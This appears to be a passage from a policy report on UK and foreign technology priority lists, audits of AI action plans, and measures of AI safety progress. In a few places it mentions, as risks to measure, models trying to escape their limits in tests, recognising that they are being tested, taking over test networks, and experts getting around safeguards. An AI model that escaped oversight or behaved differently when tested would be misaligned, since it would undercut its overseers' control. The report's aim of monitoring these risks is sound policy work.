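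Some of Kendall's measures were specific. Officials would count the life sciences companies worth more than £10 billion and those that listed on the stock market, to judge whether such companies could raise enough money to grow. They would judge trust in technology by studying the effects of the Online Safety Act and monitoring the number and cost of cyberattacks. Kendall also planned to track "responsible AI adoption" across government. Her section on measuring success included no measure of whether advanced AI systems were becoming safer.

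Seven months later, the UK Government abolished DSIT and gave overall AI strategy to a new AI Taskforce, supported by a prime ministerial adviser. But MLex's *UK govt details unfinished transfers after scrapping tech ministry* (2026) reports that the business department kept parts of AI policy, including growth and infrastructure. In September, more than seven weeks after the change, the government still had not settled who would be responsible for a few policy areas.

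Promises can lapse in a reorganisation like this without anyone deciding to drop them. A government can prevent this by publishing a list of open commitments on the day it closes a department, with the new owner and deadline for each. For AI, the list would show whether the Cabinet Office had inherited the promised consultation on binding rules.

### How other governments report

#### The United States

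Congress, auditors and outside researchers check the White House's progress. In January 2026 a House subcommittee held a hearing on the AI Action Plan. The House Science, Space, and Technology Committee's *Advancing America's AI Action Plan* (2026), the briefing for the hearing, includes questions about what obstacles the plan faced and how the White House was coordinating agencies. The only witness was Michael Kratsios, whose office had led the writing of the plan and was overseeing it, so members did not hear from anyone independent.

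The briefing also shows that the result of a check depends on its date. Six months after the plan's release, the committee could point to new money for open AI models and automated laboratories, but it described the plan's recommendation on interpretability, control and robustness without naming any new programme to carry it out. The AI Forge programme for such research began five months later.

The fullest outside check is *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026) by the Wilson Center, a Washington think tank. The center looked for public evidence of progress on each of the plan's 103 recommendations up to 27 August 2026.

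| Status | Recommendations | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Completed | 7 | 7% |
| Partly implemented | 54 | 52% |
| In progress | 9 | 9% |
| Not publicly verifiable | 33 | 32% |

The Wilson Center found that agencies had made the most progress on recommendations they could satisfy by publishing a document, and less on those that required them to build something, get money from Congress or reach agreement with companies and other governments. Even "completed" means only that an agency had produced a public administrative output, such as guidance or a programme.

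The American total of seven is not comparable with Britain's 38 of 50, because British ministers judged their own progress, while the Wilson Center required public evidence from the White House. Some of the 33 unverifiable recommendations concern national security, and agencies may have carried them out in secret.

The results on safety were mixed. CAISI, the American testing institute, had published evaluations of several Chinese models, including one evaluation conducted with its British counterpart. The Wilson Center judged that these evaluations were now a regular service, but found no public record of how agencies used the results. It also found no new enforcement of screening for synthetic DNA orders, one of the firmest promises in the plan. However, an older rule still requires federally funded scientists to use suppliers that say they screen orders.

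The Wilson Center recommends that Congress require a regular public report on all 103 recommendations. It also wants next year's review to look for results, such as trained workers and operating data centres. A similar standard for safety would require agencies to show what they had done with CAISI's findings.

Supplements to the US president's budget have set out what agencies request and spend on AI research, so a reader can compare plans with actual spending. The 90-day deadline that Kratsios and Vought gave large research agencies in July 2026 quickly shows which agencies have responded, but 90 days is too short to show whether their research has improved.

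#### South Korea, Japan and the European Union

South Korea regularly asks experts to estimate how its technology compares with that of the leading country. These estimates suit its aim of reaching 90% of the leaders' level, but the percentage can fall even when Korean technology improves. Suppose the leader's score rises from 100 to 150 while South Korea's rises from 80 to 110 (invented figures). South Korea's score has risen by more than a third, but has fallen from 80% to 73% of the leader's. The comparison also doesn't measure whether either country's AI is safe.

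Japan tracks progress on its five-year science plans with indicators such as research spending and highly cited papers, which are easy to compare from year to year. But an indicator that covers all AI research cannot show progress on safety unless officials identify the safety papers and count them separately.

In the European Union, independent auditors check some of the results. In 2024 the European Court of Auditors found that the European Commission had increased EU spending on AI research but had not done enough to ensure that anyone used the results. A ministry's own report is less likely to include such a finding, because the officials who write it usually also run the programmes.

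### What would count as progress on safety

British reports on AI safety most often cite the number of models tested, which is a poor measure of progress. It rises whenever companies release more models, even if each is more dangerous than the last. A count of research papers also measures output rather than progress, since a paper might lead every company to improve its safeguards or might never be used.

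The reports and audits of 2026 suggest several better measures, although none of the governments that wrote them has adopted the full set below.

| Measure | What it could show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Share of leading models that government testers examine before release | Whether officials can learn of a danger in time | A short or easy test counts as much as a thorough one |
| Share of serious findings that developers fix within 90 days | Whether testing makes products safer | Testers could classify fewer findings as serious |
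| Hours that experts need to defeat a model's safeguards | Whether safeguards are getting stronger | The result depends on the experts' skill and tools |
| Share of disguised orders for dangerous DNA that suppliers refuse | Whether screening works in practice | It covers only one route to a biological weapon |
| Number, severity and cost of AI incidents | How much harm is occurring | Better reporting makes the number rise |
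| Share of high-risk public AI systems with independent assurance | Whether departments check what they use | A weak certificate counts as much as a strong one |

The first two measures work best together. Britain already counts the models it tests, but the Wilson Center's audit shows that information is missing about what happens afterwards. If a government tested every model and published only that figure, its programme would look like a complete success even if developers fixed only 20% of serious faults. Tracking the second figure as well would show the government that it needed more influence over companies.

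In June 2026, according to the Wilson Center, the American administration temporarily restricted foreign access to an Anthropic model after the company's partners reported ways around its safeguards. Testers could measure such weaknesses by giving the same group of experts the same tasks for each new model and timing how long they take to get around the safeguards. A rise from two hours to 40 would be a real improvement, but it would not apply to open-weight models, whose users can often remove the safeguards.

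Test purchases would give a ministry better evidence of progress on DNA screening than a count of the suppliers that promise to screen orders. The count would show whether companies had accepted the rule, but not whether they could recognise a dangerous order. Inspectors would need permission to make test purchases, and would have to vary the orders so that suppliers could not learn to recognise the test.

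Incident figures come closest to measuring harm, and Kendall already planned to monitor the number and cost of cyberattacks. But they are easy to misread when the reporting rate changes. Suppose 200 AI incidents occur one year and companies report 20% of them, which gives 40 reports. The next year there are 150 incidents, but a new law raises the reporting rate to 40%, which gives 60 reports. The official figure has risen by half even though incidents have fallen by a quarter. A ministry should therefore estimate how many incidents go unreported, for example by surveying companies anonymously, and keep separate figures for the most serious cases.

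Even accurate incident figures would not reveal a danger that has yet to cause harm, so a country could have no serious accidents for five years while AI systems became steadily more able to cause one. For loss of control, officials have to rely on earlier signs, such as how often a model tries to escape its limits in tests and how often monitoring systems catch it. These results are less reliable if the model recognises that it is being tested, so a ministry should also report how often testers found evidence that it did.

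Ministers could choose a few of these measures now, publish the current values and name an official responsible for each. They should also decide in advance which results would make them change course. For cyberattacks, they could report both the most difficult network that AI models can take over and the number of hours experts need to defeat those models' safeguards. If models could take over harder networks and their safeguards were no harder to defeat, the danger would be growing, even if the government had completed every action in its plan.

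## Reviewing a list and judging whether past choices were good

A government reviewing its list has to balance researchers' need for steady support against the need to keep the list current. A doctorate takes about four years and a new laboratory can take longer to build, but a technology or a government can change within months. Britain listed robotics as a priority in July 2021 and had dropped it by March 2023. A student who began a robotics doctorate in autumn 2021 because of that listing would have spent most of the degree in a field that was no longer on the list.

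In 2023, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology tried to combine regular review with stability. It promised that the National Science and Technology Council, a cabinet committee, would review the five critical technologies every year, with "a high bar to major change given the need for long-term planning". The department did not say what evidence would justify a major change.

### What became of the yearly review

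The published record shows that the list stayed the same, but not whether anyone reviewed it. In its February 2024 progress update, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology still referred to "our five critical technologies". Later that year, an MP asked whether the department planned to review the framework. The department praised the framework as a policy tool but did not commit to a review, according to Parallel Parliament's *Question to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology*.

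In April 2025 the UK government published a new framework that kept all five technologies but left out the promise of a yearly review and the eight selection criteria. Derby noted that it was published "with no fanfare" and without a minister's foreword. A technology taxonomy by the Government Office for Science (GO-Science, 2025) labels these technologies with the year 2022, which suggests that the assessment behind them dates from then.

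When the list doesn't change, an outsider cannot tell whether ministers reviewed it each year and found good reasons to keep it, or simply left it alone. A one-page yearly statement would be enough to show this if it gave the date of the review, the evidence considered, the strongest candidate left out and the reason for excluding it.

Two months after the new framework came out, ministers still published a longer list. The industrial strategy of June 2025 backed six "frontier technologies", the five critical technologies plus cyber security. UKRI, the research funder, names the five on its critical technologies page, but its budget covers all six. According to the UK government, advanced connectivity, semiconductors and cyber security share £718 million of UKRI's money up to 2029/30. A cyber security company can therefore get priority funding even though its field is not officially a critical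 technology.

### British lists from 2013 to 2025

Britain's recent lists began with the Eight Great Technologies, which science minister David Willetts announced in January 2013. The Industrial Strategy of 2017 replaced them with four Grand Challenges: AI and data, clean growth, the future of mobility, and an ageing society. The government then named seven technology families in 2021 and five critical technologies in 2023.

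| Field | 2013 | 2017 | 2021 | 2023, kept in 2025 | Industrial strategy, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI, data and computing | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Engineering biology | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Quantum technologies | Added soon after | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Semiconductors or electronics | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Telecommunications | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Cyber security | No | No | No | No | Yes |
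| Energy | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Robotics | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |
| Advanced materials | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |
| Genomics and regenerative medicine | Yes | No | Genomics only | No | No |
| Space | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Agricultural science | Yes | No | No | No | No |

Only AI and data appear on every list. The Royal Academy of Engineering points out that space and agricultural science appear only on the first list, and that changes of government often bring new priorities. The dates suggest that a change of prime minister matters more than a change of party. Theresa May, Boris Johnson and Rishi Sunak, all Conservatives, each had a new list, and Labour then kept Sunak's five technologies.

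Evidence explains some of the changes. Quantum technology and AI advanced quickly after 2013, and agricultural science was always an odd choice for a list of general-purpose technologies, as Willetts conceded in his 2013 pamphlet. But it does not explain the removal of space from the list, because British companies did well in small satellites and the industry kept growing. Nobody seems to have published a reason for the removal.

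The government kept supporting these fields after they left the list. The Royal Academy of Engineering records that the fund behind the 2017 challenges also paid for a satellite test facility, robots, batteries and work on food production. Space remains one of the 17 areas in which ministers screen takeovers, and the government published a space strategy in 2026. Because a technology can lose its place on one list and keep much of its funding, the list is a poor guide to what the government supports.

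Whether a programme survives can still depend on its label. When ministers preferred challenges to technologies, Willetts asked why funding for synthetic biology was ending, and officials told him that it was "a technology not a challenge". In a shorter account, Willetts remarks that AI could easily be redefined as a challenge "if that is where the funding is". AI's unbroken record is therefore partly due to how easily it fits under different headings.

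#### New priorities in 2026

Andy Burnham's government may soon change the list again. Salmon (2026), in *Chris McDonald sets out the government's innovation priorities*, reports that McDonald, the new science minister, wants more research on defence, reindustrialisation and public services. McDonald also called grant competitions "a value-destroying activity". UKRI will rely on them less in its priority programmes, and he said ministers would have to give clearer direction in return. If so, the choice of priorities will matter more.

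Outsiders disagree about whether Britain should change its research priorities or give the current ones more time. Shortly before Burnham took office, Chatham House's *Can a Burnham government make Britain a global leader in science* (2026) called for more strategic focus. After his appointment, the Campaign for Science and Engineering (CaSE) urged him to think very carefully before changing research priorities or structures. A former ministerial adviser quoted in Times Higher Education's *Loss of DSIT opens door to ‘fundamental policy redesign’* (2026) expected "a period of policy flux".

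It is also unclear who would carry out the next review, because the UK Government has split responsibility for the listed technologies between three departments. Willetts blames a similar split in 2010, which put software and hardware in different departments, for the long delay before Britain had a semiconductor strategy.

### How the Eight Great Technologies turned out

When Willetts launched his list, he invited the audience to return in exactly ten years to see how it had done. He wanted to test whether a government could identify important general-purpose technologies and whether it could help turn them into commercial successes. In *The Eight Great Technologies 10 years on* (2023), he went through the list one technology at a time. The table summarises his evidence.

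| Technology | What went well | What went badly |
|---|---|---|
| Big data and computing | AI became a large industry, with Britain among the leaders in research | Britain's expected lead in energy-saving software mattered less than sheer data and computing power |
| Satellites | Demand for small satellites grew, as he had predicted | Mass production went abroad |
| Robotics | Drones began to carry medical supplies to the Isle of Wight | Britain had 85 robots per 10,000 workers, against 200 in the United States |
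| Synthetic biology | Britain had about half of Europe's start-ups | Green Biologics, the company he had picked as an example, closed in 2019 |
| Regenerative medicine | Several companies reached values of over $1 billion | He had stressed cells when genes mattered more, and the health service adopted treatments slowly |
| Agricultural science | The subject remained important | He gives no commercial results |
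| Advanced materials | Two companies he had named were still thriving | Much of his evidence is about new institutes and funding |
| Energy storage | Storage became central to climate policy | It lagged behind wind and solar power |

Willetts concluded that "it is not a silly list" and that the sceptics were wrong about the government's ability to identify key technologies. He admits many of his mistakes, including underestimating how long self-driving cars would take. But he was judging his own list, and he also chaired the UK Space Agency, sat on the board of the AI security company Darktrace and co-chaired a fund that invests in synthetic biology. He discloses all of this, so readers can allow for it. It is less forgivable that he counts the first orbital launch from British soil, in early 2023, as progress without mentioning that the rocket failed to reach orbit.

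The bigger problem is that he tests his choices by asking whether the eight still look important, and broad fields such as energy and advanced materials nearly always will. He chose them by condensing a government report with 53 candidates. Suppose 40 of those 53 would have looked important ten years later (an invented figure). Eight picked at random would then have included about six of the 40, on average. To show skill, Willetts would have to show that his choices did better than the candidates he left out.

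His second claim is harder to support. The review shows that British companies grew in several of these fields, but not that they grew because the fields were on the list. Willetts believes that some of these companies would not exist without the initiative. He may well be right, since the Treasury put £600 million into the eight technologies in 2012, but he does not compare them with fields that received no such help.

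### Why the effect of listing is hard to measure

The independent studies that Willetts cites measure the effect of grants. Stephen Roper of Warwick Business School compared companies that had received public research money with similar companies that had not. Turnover and employment at the funded companies grew 6% faster over three years and 28% faster over six. An official evaluation of the Biomedical Catalyst, a fund that helps medical ideas move from the laboratory to the market, estimated benefits of £4.72 for every £1 of grants to businesses.

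These results are encouraging, but a government can give grants without publishing a list of technologies. An evaluator would need to compare listed fields with similar unlisted ones to find out what listing adds. This is difficult because governments choose fields that are already growing.

Suppose private investment in a listed field triples from £100 million to £300 million in five years, while investment in a similar unlisted field rises from £100 million to £250 million. Listing can then account for only about £50 million of the £200 million increase. If £30 million of that £50 million came from investors who would otherwise have backed unlisted fields, the country gained only £20 million in investment.

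Researchers can also change how they describe their work. If a laboratory starts calling its statistics research "AI" after the government adds AI to the list, official figures will show more AI research even though the laboratory's work has not changed. An evaluator can check for this by classifying a sample of projects by their content, without looking at their titles.

The best comparison would be between technologies that narrowly made the list and those that narrowly missed it, because they were probably similar at the start. Officials published the 2021 ranking, so this comparison is possible in principle for that year, but the 2023 list can't be checked this way without the scores. Even with the scores, a handful of technologies near the cutoff would give only a rough answer. Still, publishing the runners-up takes little effort and lets someone check the choice ten years later.

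The Industrial Strategy Advisory Council, an independent committee that advises the government, is now the body best placed to evaluate Britain's priorities. Ministers wound up its predecessor, the Industrial Strategy Council, which Willetts thinks could have held them to account. In its *Annual Report 2026* (2026), the new council says that the strategy's priorities remain the right ones but that change is too slow. This is an informed opinion, because the council is still developing its method for measuring the strategy's effects. Much of its evidence comes from discussions with businesses in the eight sectors that the strategy favours, and they are unlikely to say that the government chose the wrong sectors.

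A good evaluation does not guarantee that a programme will last, either. The Biomedical Catalyst survived, but Willetts reports that it suffered funding cuts and uncertainty.

### How lists go wrong

A reviewer can test whether a list is too long by asking officials which project they turned down because of it. If they cannot name one, the list is not guiding their spending. A long list can still be useful for screening takeovers or exports, where missing a dangerous technology is worse than including a harmless one, but that does not justify using it to divide a research budget.

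Merging entries makes a list shorter without making it more selective. The Eight Great Technologies covered so much science that most applied researchers could easily have found a place on the list. Broad categories do let researchers follow a discovery wherever it leads, and a ministry can keep a broad heading and still be selective by naming a few priorities under it.

**Lobbying** is harder to detect, because the people who know most about a technology often gain from its selection. It can also happen inside government. Willetts, a former minister, suspects that telecommunications and semiconductors joined the list in 2023 partly because the culture department's experts in both were moving to DSIT, though security concerns would also explain the choices. Reviewers could test such suspicions if officials recorded who proposed each technology and what the proposer stood to gain.

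Governments also copy one another, sometimes for good reasons such as the fear of losing access to a technology. It is a warning sign when officials cite other countries' lists more readily than evidence about their own.

The harm from **neglecting unlisted fields** is the easiest to miss, because nobody reports on work that did not happen. After the 2015 election, the new business secretary, Sajid Javid, opposed backing particular technologies. Innovate UK, the innovation agency, lost much of its budget and disbanded its expert technology teams. When later ministers wanted to choose technologies again, they had fewer experts to help them. In 2023 CaSE asked ministers to stick to their five chosen technologies, since earlier lists had not lasted long, but also to leave room for other important fields. A ministry can leave room by reserving part of its research budget for good proposals on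 any subject.

The oldest objection is that governments should not choose at all. Critics point to Concorde and Britain's gas-cooled nuclear reactors, which cost a great deal and sold badly. They want ministers to fund basic research, offer tax credits to every company and leave the choice of technologies to investors. Willetts replies that governments cannot avoid choosing, because they have to decide where to build roads, which rules to write first and what to ask for in trade talks. He also argues that companies rarely invest in a general-purpose technology until somebody has found a use for it, so public money matters most before then.

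His example of offshore wind is persuasive. Britain designed a successful subsidy for wind power but took little interest in who would build the turbines and wind farms, and he says the main beneficiary was the Danish company Ørsted. The example supports choosing openly and carefully. It does not show that ministers will choose well, so a list needs a way to correct mistakes.

### Setting the bar for change

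A ministry can make "a high bar" precise by deciding in advance how clearly a new technology must outscore a listed one to replace it. Suppose a list has five places, the fifth technology scores 62 and the sixth scores 60, and each score can move by three points from year to year by chance. The two could swap places every year. If the new technology has to lead by ten points, or score higher at two reviews in a row, chance will rarely change the list.

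Under this rule, a technology that has become more important may wait two years for its place on the list. That delay is acceptable for a list of broad fields, because fields such as engineering biology rarely gain or lose importance within a year. Ministers should be able to overrule the result in an emergency if they publish their reasons.

A ministry also has to decide what happens to people already working on a technology it drops. It should normally start no new programmes but let existing grants run to their end. An institution can also change its focus. The Cell Therapy Catapult, a centre that helps companies turn research into treatments, became the Cell and Gene Therapy Catapult when gene therapy became more important, and companies kept the laboratories and expertise they relied on. Willetts concludes that institutions tend to outlast programmes because even sceptical ministers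 come to value them.

### How often to review AI safety priorities

A useful review has to examine the work done under the heading of AI, including the safety research. Asking every year whether AI is still a critical technology is almost pointless, because the answer will be yes, even though the meaning of the term has changed enormously since 2013, when ministers were thinking mainly of big data.

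Safety priorities can go out of date quickly. In April 2026, an AI took over the AI Security Institute's easy test network for the first time, and in December the institute reported that models had beaten its hardest one. If officials had set their priorities in April and reviewed them yearly, the next review would have been in April 2027. Six-monthly reviews would have been no better in this case, because they would have taken place in October, before the result, and then in April. Only a review triggered by the result would have started in December.

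The table assumes that new developments can come at any time of year.

| Kind of review | Average wait | Best suited to | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly | 6 months | Budgets and subfields | Research topics can be out of date for most of the year |
| Six-monthly | 3 months | Topics for short projects | Universities cannot plan, and staff spend more time on reviews |
| Triggered by an event | Days or weeks | Serious incidents and sudden jumps in capability | Slow changes never trigger it, and headlines may trigger it too often |

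More frequent reviews help less than expected if grants are slow. If a grant competition takes nine months, the average time between a new danger and the first grant is 15 months with yearly reviews and 12 months with six-monthly ones. Cutting the competition to three months would reduce the average to nine months, even with yearly reviews. A ministry with slow grants should therefore speed them up before it adds reviews.

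The three kinds of review work best at different levels. A ministry could reconsider the list of broad technologies every five years, the subfields under AI every year, and individual research topics every six months, as DARPA does for AI Forge. It could also name a few events that would force an immediate review of the affected topics:

- a model passes the hardest available test of a dangerous ability in every run
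- researchers defeat a safeguard that government guidance relies on
- an AI system causes serious harm outside a test, or escapes its operators' control
- a company releases an open-weight model with an ability that testers had classed as dangerous

The institute's chief scientist, rather than a minister, should decide whether one of these events has happened, because a minister may prefer to ignore it. Ministers would then have 30 days to publish their decision and their reasons.

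Safety topics also need a different test for removal than commercial technologies do. Low interest from companies and investors can be a reason to drop a commercial technology, but it may be why a safety topic needs public money. Officials should drop a safety topic only if researchers have solved the problem, someone else is reliably paying for the work, or a better approach has replaced it. The White House gave none of these reasons when it removed AI assurance from its list in August 2026.
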